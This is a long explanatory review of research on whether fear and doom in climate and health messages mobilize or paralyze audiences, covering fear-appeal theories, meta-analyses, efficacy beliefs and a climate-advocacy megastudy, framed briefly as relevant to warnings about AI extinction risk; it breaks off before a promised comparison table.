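# Fear and Doom in Climate Messages: Whether They Mobilize or Paralyze, and What Carries Over to AI Extinction Risk

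## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Climate communication is what scientists, journalists and campaigners tell the public about global warming. People in the field have argued for decades over whether to use fear. Some want warnings to show the worst that could happen, because they think people act only once they see how bad things could become. Others think talk of catastrophe leads people into denial, numbness or fatalism. Both are claims about cause and effect, so experiments and the record of past campaigns can help test them. Much of the relevant research comes from public health, where campaigners have long used frightening messages about smoking, dangerous driving and disease. People now face the same choice when they warn about AI extinction risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from humans.

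### The case for alarm and the case against it

The journalist David Wallace-Wells makes the fullest argument for alarm in *Time to Panic* (2019), an essay for the New York Times. He first argues that a calm tone was inaccurate, because emissions were still rising and the most likely outcomes for 2100 lay between two and four degrees Celsius of warming. His political argument, which matters most here, is that complacency is a much bigger problem than fatalism. In late 2018, 73 percent of Americans told pollsters that global warming was happening, yet most would not pay $10 a month to address it, and voters in Washington State rejected a modest carbon tax. Wallace-Wells asks whether such people refuse because they think it is too late or because they don't yet think the payment is necessary. If the second answer is right, a message that makes a few readers lose hope but makes many more lose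 their complacency is worth sending.

He also cites precedents such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which reviewers called alarmist and which led to the American ban on the pesticide DDT. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that knowledge of the worst cases can compel action, and cites the public alarm over "nuclear winter" in 1983. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg takes a similar view; Dialogue Earth quotes her telling delegates at Davos, "I want you to panic." The precedents are weaker evidence than they look, because they were picked out after they had succeeded, with no count of the frightening books and campaigns that changed nothing. Ten years also passed between *Silent Spring* and the ban.

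The opposing case is about what frightened people do next. In *Seeing Is Believing*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2020) agrees with Wallace-Wells that the public is too calm. When one of her doctoral students had people rate a list of hazards, climate change scored far below the average on dread. But Weber still thinks fear is a bad remedy. Fear is unpleasant, so people look for the quickest way to relieve it, and one protective step is often enough, even if it does little about the danger. Weber calls this the single-action bias and first noticed it among farmers in Illinois. Climate action takes sustained effort, which she thinks fear cannot produce. She would rather have people look forward to the pride of being part of the solution.

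The climate scientist Michael Mann describes a different route to inaction, through hopelessness. Mann (2017), in *Fear Won't Save Us*, argued that an earlier article by Wallace-Wells overstated the science in a way that makes the problem look unsolvable, and he has since campaigned against doomism, the claim that nobody can now prevent catastrophe. Mike Hulme, a British climate researcher, thinks that the vocabulary of catastrophe leaves people numb and apathetic, according to Grist. It is plausible that readers who see a terrible danger and no way to reduce it will reduce their fear instead, by looking away or deciding that the warning is exaggerated, but it is unclear how many people do. Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, write that doom-mongering convinces many would-be advocates that the cause is hopeless, but their examples are hostile posts on Twitter,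 which are evidence that doomers exist but don't show that doom made an active person passive.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Mann wants scientists to be frank about the risks, and Wallace-Wells ends his essay by saying the world can still avoid three degrees of warming. They disagree on the factual question of whether a vivid worst case gives most readers a lasting sense of urgency or a feeling they soon escape.

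Some objections to alarm would stand even if fear reliably mobilized people, so experiments on audiences can't answer them. Mann complained that the article exaggerated the near-term danger from frozen methane. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied to Kemp and colleagues that scientists and the public already give catastrophic scenarios too much prominence. The political theorist Alison McQueen (2018), in *Wages of Fear*, lists critics who find fear-mongering incompatible with democratic values.

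### What it would mean for fear to work

"Alarm works" can mean at least four things: that a frightening message makes people more concerned, wins support for a policy, changes what people do, or builds a movement. People tend to treat these results as one. Chapman and colleagues (2017) criticize a similar simplification in the debate, which they say treats emotions as simple levers, each with one fixed result.

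Concern is the easiest to change because a message acts on it directly. Support for a policy requires more than concern, since a worried person may doubt that a carbon tax would cut emissions or think that someone else should pay it. This could also explain the American polls that Wallace-Wells reads as complacency, because people can believe in global warming, and even worry about it, but still think that spending ten dollars a month on it isn't worthwhile.

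Behaviour also depends on effort and habit. Supporting stricter fuel standards in a survey takes a second, but driving less takes effort every week, and someone who lives far from a bus route may have no choice. If Weber is right about the single-action bias, people may also act once and stop, so a researcher who measures the first action would record a success that a follow-up a year later would not find. A strategy's popularity among communicators is also a poor guide to whether it changes behaviour. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote feedback on people's carbon footprints, but such feedback failed to change behaviour in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 experiment that compared many strategies.

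A movement is a further step, because it depends on people finding one another. In a Dutch survey from the 1980s, 74 percent of respondents opposed the stationing of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and 4 percent took part in a large demonstration against it. To march, a sympathiser needed several things that a frightening leaflet does very little to provide: contact with the peace movement, acquaintances who were going, some belief that the march would influence the government, and a day free of illness and work.

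The inference also fails in the other direction. A message that led four people in a hundred to protest and left the other 96 unchanged would barely change average opinion, but an organiser would consider it a success. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested climate messages in 63 countries and found that the best message differed by outcome.

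### Threat, efficacy and backfire

A fear appeal is a message that describes a harm to persuade people to help avert it. Much climate coverage describes a harm but doesn't recommend any action. For example, a news report that only describes collapsing ice sheets uses catastrophic framing, which presents an issue mainly through its worst outcomes. The report is not a fear appeal, so findings about fear appeals apply to it only loosely.

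*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 248 samples from earlier experiments, also separates depicted fear from experienced fear. Depicted fear is how frightening a message's content is, and experienced fear is how afraid its readers feel. An author controls only the content, and researchers often don't measure how readers feel. They asked participants about their fear in only 71 of the 248 samples.

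The threat in a fear appeal has two components. Severity is how bad the message makes the harm seem, and susceptibility is how likely it makes the harm seem to affect the reader. Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate both with an old study of breast-cancer education. Telling women that many die of the disease raises severity, while telling them that one woman in fourteen will develop it and that "You also run that risk!" raises susceptibility. Climate messages can easily raise severity without raising susceptibility. For example, a reader in Ohio may accept that four degrees of warming would make cities in South Asia lethally hot but still feel in no personal danger.

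Efficacy is the belief that something can be done about a threat, and it takes three forms. Self-efficacy is the belief that I can take the recommended action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the harm. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can bring about the change. A smoker needs only the first two, the beliefs that she can quit and that quitting will protect her lungs. Wallace-Wells's remarks on diet show how climate change is different. He could easily eat fewer hamburgers, so his self-efficacy is high, but he thinks the effect on the climate would be trivial, so his response efficacy is low. He puts his faith in laws instead, which people have to act together to pass. The advice to "give people something to do" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean an easy action that has little effect or an effective one that nobody can take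 alone.

These terms also make the case against alarm more precise. Mann worries about messages that combine high threat with low efficacy. That is no reason to expect paralysis from an equally frightening message that leaves readers convinced they can help, so a test of one kind of message provides little evidence about the other.

A message backfires when people who see it end up further from what the communicator intended than people who saw no message. People also use the word for milder failures. Suppose average concern on a 100-point scale is 50 among people who saw nothing, 56 after a calm message and 53 after a dire one. A communicator who wants to raise concern should prefer the calm message, but the dire one also raised concern, so it did not backfire. It would have had no effect if the score had been 50, and would have backfired only if the score had been below 50.

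The meaning of a result therefore depends on the comparison group. When a study included a group that received no message, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the frightening message with that. Otherwise, they compared it with a neutral or less frightening message. They describe any negative result as a backfire, but when the comparison was a less frightening message, a negative result would mean only that more fear did worse than less.

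### Effect size and sample size

Different studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If answers to a 100-point question about a carbon tax have a standard deviation of 20, and people who saw a message score 5.8 points higher on average than people who did not, then d = 5.8 / 20 = 0.29. Tannenbaum and colleagues found the same average effect in their analysis of how fear appeals change attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

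*CL*, a teaching note from East Carolina University, converts d into a probability by dividing it by the square root of 2 and finding the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the result. For d = 0.29, the result is 0.205, and 58 percent of the distribution lies below it. So a random person who saw the message will outscore a random person who did not about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. For comparison, a random young man is taller than a random young woman 92 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d of 2.00. The 58 percent is not the share of people whom the message persuaded, and the conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

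Fear appeals frightened people more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples with a measure of felt fear, the appeals raised fear by d = 1.00 and moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by d = 0.30. In about four-fifths of all the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the appeal, so the average is weak evidence for or against Weber's claim that fear fails to sustain action.

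Small effects are hard to detect in small experiments. In *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, the statistician Robert Lehr (1992) proposed a rule of thumb equivalent to 16 / d² people per group. An experiment of that size has 80 percent power, meaning that if the true effect is d, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. The rule gives about 190 people per group for d = 0.29 and 1,600 for d = 0.10.

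| Effect size d | Difference in points, if the standard deviation is 20 | Chance that a random person who saw the message scores higher | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 53% | 1,600 |
| 0.29 | 5.8 | 58% | 190 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 64% | 64 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 76% | 16 |

An experiment with 190 people per group would detect a true effect of 0.10 only about 16 percent of the time. A finding of "no effect" from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence against a small benefit or a small harm. Comparing two messages with each other requires more people. If a dire message has an effect of 0.29 and a hopeful one an effect of 0.19, 450 people per group are enough to show that either works better than no message, but detecting the difference between the two requires 1,600 per group.

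For yes-or-no outcomes, Lehr's rule estimates the number of people needed per group as 16 × p × (1 − p) divided by the square of the difference between the two groups' rates, where p is the average of those rates. If a message raised attendance at a demonstration from 4 percent of those who saw it to 5 percent, the crowd would grow by a quarter, but detecting that change would take 16 × 0.045 × 0.955 / 0.01², or nearly 6,900 people per group. An experimenter with a thousand participants can measure their opinions reasonably well but has little chance of detecting an effect this size on turnout.

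## How frightening to make a message

Since 1953, psychologists have run experiments on how frightening a warning should be, mostly with health messages, and they have disagreed for nearly as long.

### From tooth decay to theories of fear

The psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students one of three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. According to *Attitude and Opinion Change*, an abstract of their 1953 paper, the versions contained the same information about tooth decay and the same advice, and differed only in how strongly they appealed to fear. The most frightening lecture was the least effective, and students who heard the mildest one reported the largest improvement in how they looked after their teeth.

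Janis and Feshbach blamed three psychological defences, which *Appeal to fear in health care* lists: frightened people may stop thinking about the topic, turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, or ward off the message by forgetting it or playing down the danger. Janis and Terwilliger (1962) looked for these defences in 31 adults. They interviewed them about smoking, then showed them either a mild or a strong warning printed on cards. They concluded that strong fear motivates people to resist a message.

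This work led to the curvilinear model, which predicts that persuasion rises as a message goes from mild to moderately frightening, because fear gives people a reason to act, and then declines once the message is frightening enough to make them defensive. The dental experiment showed only the decline, since even the moderate lecture did worse than the mild one.

Contrary results soon followed. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* recounts that Howard Leventhal and his colleagues found a high-fear appeal more effective than a moderate one at persuading Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots. But other researchers replicated the dental result several times, so researchers now needed a theory that explained why fear sometimes helped and sometimes didn't.

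Leventhal proposed in 1970 that a frightening message starts two parallel processes. In danger control, people deal with the threat, for example by getting a tetanus shot. In fear control, they deal with the feeling, for example by putting tetanus out of their minds. Someone who finds a lump and avoids the doctor is controlling her fear while the danger grows. Leventhal's account didn't predict which process would dominate.

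Protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers published in 1975, concentrates on beliefs and gives the feeling of fear a minor role. In its original form, three beliefs multiply:

protection motivation = severity × susceptibility × response efficacy

In Rogers's 1975 formula, people have no motivation to protect themselves if they think the threat is harmless, won't happen to them, or can't be averted by the proposed remedy. A person may be certain that a disease is deadly and that she will catch it, but if she thinks the vaccine is useless, she has no reason to get vaccinated. Under this formula, a warning without a credible remedy is ineffective but not harmful. Rogers added self-efficacy in 1983.

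### Witte's model, step by step

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, wanted a single theory that covered both the successes and the failures of fear appeals, so she combined the earlier ideas into the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). The model applies, for example, to a homeowner who receives a leaflet about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps up from the ground and can cause lung cancer.

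She first appraises the threat by judging how bad lung cancer would be and how likely her own house is to contain radon. If she decides that her area has none, she feels little fear and throws the leaflet away. If the threat seems both serious and likely, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her want to act.

She then appraises efficacy, which is whether ventilating the house would remove the gas and whether she could afford to have it done. If the leaflet doesn't include this information, she relies on her past experience and existing beliefs.

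Her response depends on how the two appraisals compare. If the remedy seems adequate to the threat, she tries to control the danger and orders a test kit. If the threat seems greater than her ability to deal with it, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that radon is a scare story. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, concludes that health messages can backfire if they frighten people without explaining how to reduce the risk.

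Witte thinks that beliefs about threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, while fear itself leads them to reject it. Under her model, how frightening a message should be therefore depends on the audience. More threat should help people who feel able to deal with it, but past some point it should produce denial in those who don't, as in the curvilinear model. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte offered the model as a guide to environmental as well as medical risks.

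The model is also easy to defend after the fact, because anyone can attribute a failed campaign to low efficacy. A fair test has to set or measure efficacy in advance. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the experiments available at the time and found that behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message. It also found that fear appeals set off both helpful and defensive responses.

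### What Tannenbaum and colleagues found

The largest test of these theories is the 2015 analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues. They screened 430 reports and kept 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. An experiment needed to measure only one of attitudes, intentions or behaviour to qualify.

The table lists the average effect of 0.29 and the main comparisons, with 95 percent intervals that show how precise each estimate is. An effect is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero.

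| Type of sample or comparison | Effect size d | 95 percent interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
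| Message raises severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Message raises severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Environmental or social topic | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| High compared with moderate depicted fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. That partly fits Weber's view that fear prompts single acts, although the effect on repeated actions was still positive. It may also help explain why the early experiments disagreed, since people can get a tetanus shot in one visit but have to keep brushing their teeth. Dental hygiene had the smallest average effect of the ten topics in the pool, at 0.06 across 14 samples. Janis and Feshbach may therefore have picked a topic on which fear has unusually little effect, though the differences between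 topics could be due to chance.

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that making a moderately frightening message more frightening neither helps nor harms. They compared high with moderate fear using only studies with at least three levels of fear, because one team's "moderate" message can be another team's "low" one. The difference in effect was −0.05.

The data are too imprecise to support that much confidence. The interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could cancel the average benefit of a fear appeal or nearly double it. Individual results ranged from −2.58 to 1.06. The highest came from a low-efficacy condition in a 1966 experiment by Godwin Chu, although Witte would expect extra fear to do damage when efficacy is low.

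The inverted U may also hold within individuals. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites recent studies that measured the same person's responses at different levels of fear, whereas earlier studies compared separate groups. The recent studies did find a curve, but there were too few of them to pool. Some experiments, such as Leventhal's at Yale and Chu's, have favoured very frightening messages, but across the 21 samples such messages worked no better on average than moderately frightening ones.

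How much a message frightens people is a poor guide to how well it persuades them. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments on road-safety messages and found a very large effect on fear, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. But in the 27 driving-safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

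### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

Under the strong efficacy hypothesis, a fear appeal without an efficacy statement will backfire, while under the weak efficacy hypothesis it will have a smaller effect or none. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without efficacy statements still had an average effect of 0.21, so they rejected the strong hypothesis and accepted the weak one. They also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

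This is good evidence against the claim that alarming messages generally backfire. But people who read a message without an efficacy statement may already know of a remedy. A student who reads an alarming leaflet about HIV probably knows about condoms, so the leaflet can work without mentioning them. The result is much weaker evidence about readers who believe that no remedy exists, and those are the readers Mann worries about.

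A fear appeal can also fail even when fear appeals work on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85 percent of the variation between samples reflected real differences rather than chance, so some fear appeals work far better than others. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

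### Messages that mention death

Of the 248 samples, 89 involved a message that explicitly mentioned death. According to terror management theory, people first respond to such reminders by pushing the thought of their own death away, for instance by disputing the risk. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they protect themselves by bolstering their self-esteem and pursuing long-term goals.

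The theory predicts that mentioning death in a fear appeal will help if the message recommends something that boosts self-esteem, such as dieting, and hurt if it asks people to give up something they take pride in, such as a tan. It also predicts that a message that mentions death will work better after a delay than immediately.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for any of these, because the intervals they compared overlapped. But all the averages leaned in the predicted direction:

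- For behaviour that enhances self-esteem, the effect was 0.39 with a mention of death and 0.22 without.
- For behaviour that threatens self-esteem, it was −0.11 with a mention of death and 0.48 without.
- Messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16 on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a strict test, since two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. The difference of 0.59 in the second comparison is barely significant when calculated directly from the published figures. But it depends on only six samples without a mention of death, and Tannenbaum and colleagues' regression analyses also found no support for the theory. This test didn't confirm the theory, but it was too weak to refute it.

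Messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. By the same calculation, the difference is 0.18, give or take 0.15. Mentioning death may not be the cause, because the messages also differed in topic. Warnings about dangerous driving, for example, have little effect anyway and may mention death more often than others. The coders also looked only for the word itself, so a leaflet on lung cancer that avoided the word counted as not mentioning death. Still, these results don't suggest that mentioning death makes a message more persuasive in the short run.

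### Why other researchers reached a gloomier conclusion

Two years before Tannenbaum and colleagues published their analysis, Peters, Ruiter and Kok's *Threatening communication* (2013) reached a much more cautious conclusion from far fewer studies. It included only the six experiments that measured behaviour and used a full factorial design, which varies threat and efficacy independently, so that some participants get high threat with high efficacy, some high threat with low efficacy, and so on.

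In the six studies that Peters and colleagues analysed, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They advised communicators to use threatening messages only if a pilot study shows that their campaign raises efficacy. Most of the same researchers later wrote that fear appeals change behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances" (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2017).

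Tannenbaum and colleagues and Peters and colleagues disagree largely because they used different rules for including studies. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 antismoking experiment, the threatening message had no effect on intentions when paired with low efficacy (d = −0.01, 277 people) and a large effect when paired with high efficacy (d = 0.81, 278 people). Tannenbaum and colleagues counted these as two samples, which together average to a moderately positive effect. Peters and colleagues' rules would exclude the experiment because it measured intentions, not behaviour.

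Each set of rules has a drawback. Tannenbaum and colleagues could draw on a huge pool of studies, but their figures of 0.43 with efficacy statements and 0.21 without come mostly from different studies, which also differed in topic and audience. They acknowledge that such comparisons are correlational. A factorial experiment avoids this problem because only threat and efficacy vary. But six studies are very few, and experiments that vary efficacy can be tiny. Smerecnik and Ruiter's 2010 experiment on condom use found that threat had an effect of −0.19 with low efficacy and 0.76 with high efficacy, each based on two groups of 15 people. By Lehr's rule, groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1 or larger. Finding no effect of threat at low efficacy is therefore weak evidence that the effect is zero.

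The findings differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The weak efficacy hypothesis allows that threat may have no effect when efficacy is low, so Peters and colleagues' result is compatible with it. The conclusions differ in practice when the communicator doesn't know the audience's sense of efficacy. The large average is a reasonable guide for health messages, where the remedy is often familiar. The six factorial studies, though few, seem more relevant to climate change, where many people doubt that anything they do will matter.

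### Which kind of efficacy matters

Bigsby and Albarracín separated statements about self-efficacy from those about response efficacy, which Tannenbaum and colleagues had treated as one category. They started from the earlier list of studies, searched for new ones up to September 2019, and ended with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. They counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes and found an average effect of 0.31.

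Fear appeals that said the recommended action works (response efficacy) had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it works. Information about self-efficacy made almost no difference, with effects of 0.29 when a message included it and 0.31 when it didn't. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore advise communicators always to explain that the recommended action works.

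They also looked at messages that undermined efficacy, such as a warning that readers could contract HIV even while using a condom. These messages test the strong hypothesis more directly than messages that don't mention efficacy. In seventeen comparisons the message cast doubt on the remedy, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In the ten comparisons where the message undermined readers' confidence in their own ability, the average effect was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither kind backfired on average. Bigsby and Albarracín caution that researchers may have written more persuasive messages for the fear group than for the comparison group.

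A further analysis covered 19 comparisons in which every message was frightening and only the efficacy information varied. Positive efficacy information raised intentions and behaviour by d = 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues had found. Some of the comparison messages undermined efficacy, so 0.79 probably overstates the gain from adding such information to a message that lacks it. The average effect is still large, whereas moving from moderate to high fear made no difference on average. This suggests using any remaining space in a moderately frightening draft to explain why the remedy works.

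The finding on self-efficacy is less certain. Only one of the 84 papers in the analysis varied self-efficacy on its own. People may also need little reassurance that they can get a vaccination but a lot of help to quit smoking. In *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (Medical Xpress, 2015), Albarracín, who worked on both meta-analyses, advised against relying on fear alone and thought training people in the skills they need would usually work better. Her later analysis counted skills training as self-efficacy information and found no added benefit from it, but it had little data on this.

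*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis, examines the hostile reaction that Janis and Feshbach described. Messages about what people lose by failing to act provoked no more resistance than messages about what they gain by acting (a correlation of −0.02 across 12 studies). This only slightly weakens the case that fear makes people hostile, because loss messages can be much milder than fear appeals. When a message did make people angry, it tended to persuade them less.

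*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 studies, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. That study added a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus, also the subject of Leventhal's messages at Yale, and found no difference in uptake.

### From health to climate

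There is little direct evidence on environmental messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 in 13 environmental or social samples, close to their overall average. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06 for environmental topics, from 11 comparisons and 2,228 people, after adjusting for efficacy information. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.06 is about one point. Their estimate could be lower because they left out attitudes, which are easier to change than intentions or behaviour. The environmental category is also broader than climate change, and the older of the two pools includes a 1975 experiment on the energy crisis. Most questions about climate messages therefore require extrapolating from health, which differs from climate in three important ways.

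Health warnings usually describe harm to the reader, while climate messages often stress how severe the harm would be without stressing how likely the reader is to suffer it. In samples where messages stressed only severity, Tannenbaum and colleagues found positive effects on attitudes and intentions but no clear effect on behaviour (an interval from −0.08 to 0.42). When messages stressed both severity and the reader's susceptibility, the effect on behaviour was clearly positive (0.24 to 0.63).

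Climate messages mostly can't recommend a remedy that works for one person acting alone, as health messages can with a tetanus shot. *Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis that applies Witte's model to climate messages, notes that the problem requires cooperation at both the individual and the collective level. This makes it hard to honestly follow Bigsby and Albarracín's advice to say that the remedy works (response efficacy) when the remedy is a personal one. Neither they nor Tannenbaum and colleagues coded messages for collective efficacy, so their results don't show whether it could replace response efficacy.

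The third difference is that a newspaper reader can skip a warning. Participants in a typical experiment see a single warning because a researcher has asked them to, and more than half of the samples in the large pool consisted of university students. If frightened people protect themselves mainly by avoiding the next message, as Janis and Feshbach thought, an experiment with one compulsory message will miss most of the harm.

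Repetition might also change the result. In a 1977 experiment by Skilbeck and colleagues, a high-fear message did better than a moderate one after a single exposure (d = 0.58) but worse after several (d = −0.43). Neither difference is reliable, because the groups had only 17 to 25 people each, but the possibility matters because people who follow climate news see alarming messages repeatedly.

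## What the audience is asked to do: personal and collective efficacy

No one can remedy climate change by acting alone, so climate communicators usually ask their readers to act together with other people.

### Why a personal remedy is not enough

Suppose a woman reads a frightening article and decides to fly and drive less, which cuts her carbon dioxide emissions by two tonnes a year. She knows she can do it, so her self-efficacy is high. But the world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so she has removed one part in 20 billion, and her response efficacy is close to zero.

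Rogers's 1975 formula multiplies the beliefs together. Suppose she scores each belief from 0 to 1 and rates the severity of climate change at 0.9 and her own susceptibility at 0.8. If the remedy were a vaccine that worked nine times out of ten, her motivation would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. With her two tonnes as the remedy, the last number is 0.00000000005, so her motivation is close to zero. A more frightening article can't fix this, because the product would still be close to zero even if both threat scores rose to 1.

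Some people cut their emissions because they think it is right regardless of the effect, and others because they hope their neighbours will copy them. A message about melting ice sheets doesn't give people either reason.

Collective efficacy could fill the gap because a group can aim at something large enough to matter. Suppose 100,000 people campaign for a law that would cut emissions by 500 million tonnes a year, and they raise its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The expected saving is 50 million tonnes a year, or 500 tonnes per campaigner, 250 times what the woman saves by travelling less. The figures are invented, but they show how someone could reasonably think that her own travel hardly matters and that her membership of a campaign does.

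A person benefits from a law whether or not she campaigned for it. If every campaigner contributes equally, her joining raises the chance of success by one in a million. Even if the law is worth $1,000 to her, her contribution is worth only a tenth of a cent to her, which is less than the value of the evening she would spend at a meeting. A purely self-interested person would stay at home and let others do the work, which economists call free riding. Confidence in the group doesn't solve this and could make it worse, since a group that is sure to win doesn't seem to need her.

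She therefore needs a reason to think the group can succeed and a reason to take part herself. The second could be a sense of duty, or something only participants get, such as friends or the pleasure of a march.

### Correlation and manipulation

If a survey found that people who believe climate action works also do more of it, that would be a poor guide to what a message can achieve. People may come to believe in a campaign after joining it, or distress could explain both the belief and the action. Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues, in *Evidence for motivated control* (2025), found that people who were more distressed about climate change had stronger efficacy beliefs. They suggest that distress motivates people to believe they can help, and that this belief then encourages them to act. They describe their evidence as correlational and call for experiments.

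Their finding is some evidence against the simple argument that alarm backfires because distress makes people feel helpless. But it doesn't refute that argument, because people who felt helpless may have stopped letting the subject distress them, and a survey would then count them as calm.

Van Zomeren, Spears and Leach (2010) ran an experiment that varied both fear of the climate crisis and group efficacy, their term for collective efficacy. Participants given more reason to think that people could solve the problem together were more willing to take environmental action. Because the experiment changed the belief, it is better evidence than a correlation that the belief affects willingness to act, though it measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

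Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, divided political efficacy into three beliefs. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that they can easily take part, external efficacy is the belief that officials will respond, and response efficacy is the belief that the policy would reduce the harm. A citizen who writes to a regulator needs all three, because her letter is pointless if the regulator ignores it or the regulation doesn't work.

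In a June 2014 experiment, 425 American adults each received one of four news articles. The control article described only the damage that climate change would do in the United States. The other three also described a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30 percent. One stressed that commenting on the proposal was easy, another that the agency took comments into account, and the third that the rule would help.

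All three efficacy articles made readers more hopeful. On a seven-point scale, hope averaged 3.23 after the control article and 4.24 after the article on response efficacy, the only one that raised hope among conservatives. But none of the articles had a significant overall effect on whether readers intended to contact officials, protest, donate or visit the EPA's comment page.

Feldman and Hart nevertheless report an indirect effect, in which efficacy information raised hope and hope raised participation. The experiment varied the efficacy information but not hope, so the second step is only a correlation between how hopeful readers felt and what they said they would do. People who already cared about the subject may have scored higher on both. Frightened readers also intended to do more, and two of the efficacy articles made political moderates less afraid, which may have offset some of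 the benefit of making them more hopeful.

The lack of an overall effect is weak evidence that efficacy messages fail. By Lehr's rule, a study with about 106 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.39 or more. The control article was also a third as long as the others and didn't mention the EPA's proposal, so even a positive result could have come from learning about the proposal.

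### The largest test

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) had far more statistical power. A megastudy is a single experiment that tests many messages on the same outcomes against a common control group. Goldwert's team invited researchers to submit short online exercises, received 60, and chose 16 with an expert panel's help. They added a seventeenth, writing a letter to a child about one's efforts for the planet, because it had done well among Americans in the earlier 63-country study. The sample was 31,324 US residents, with about 1,740 assigned to each exercise and to a control group that watched a video on tying knots. That was enough to reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.10.

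Participants then had a chance to act, and the researchers sorted the actions into three kinds of advocacy:

- Public advocacy meant signing up for a newsletter, sharing a video, or committing to a climate march or a conversation about climate change.
- Political advocacy meant signing a petition, writing to a representative or supporting climate-friendly candidates.
- Financial advocacy meant donating to an environmental organisation or committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels.

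The researchers delivered the letters and supplied real money that participants could donate. They focused on collective action partly because earlier research had found that presenting climate solutions as individual actions made people feel helpless and worry about free riders.

The most consistently effective message combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking part. It raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30), political advocacy by 6 (d = 0.16) and financial advocacy by 6 (d = 0.18). These are points on a scale that averages several actions, so a rise of 10 does not mean that 10% more people acted. A message about keeping America's landscapes pure and sacred did about as well on all three, and the differences between the two could be due to chance. The landscapes message also raised financial advocacy among Republicans by 7 points, while most of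 the other messages had little effect on them.

One exercise resembled a fear appeal. Participants saw text and pictures about rising seas, droughts and heat waves, and read that children, the elderly and the poor would suffer most although they had done least to cause the problem. They then read that collective action and innovation could prevent this injustice. The table compares this exercise's results with those of the winning message, using figures from Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. The rows for letters are converted from their odds ratios.

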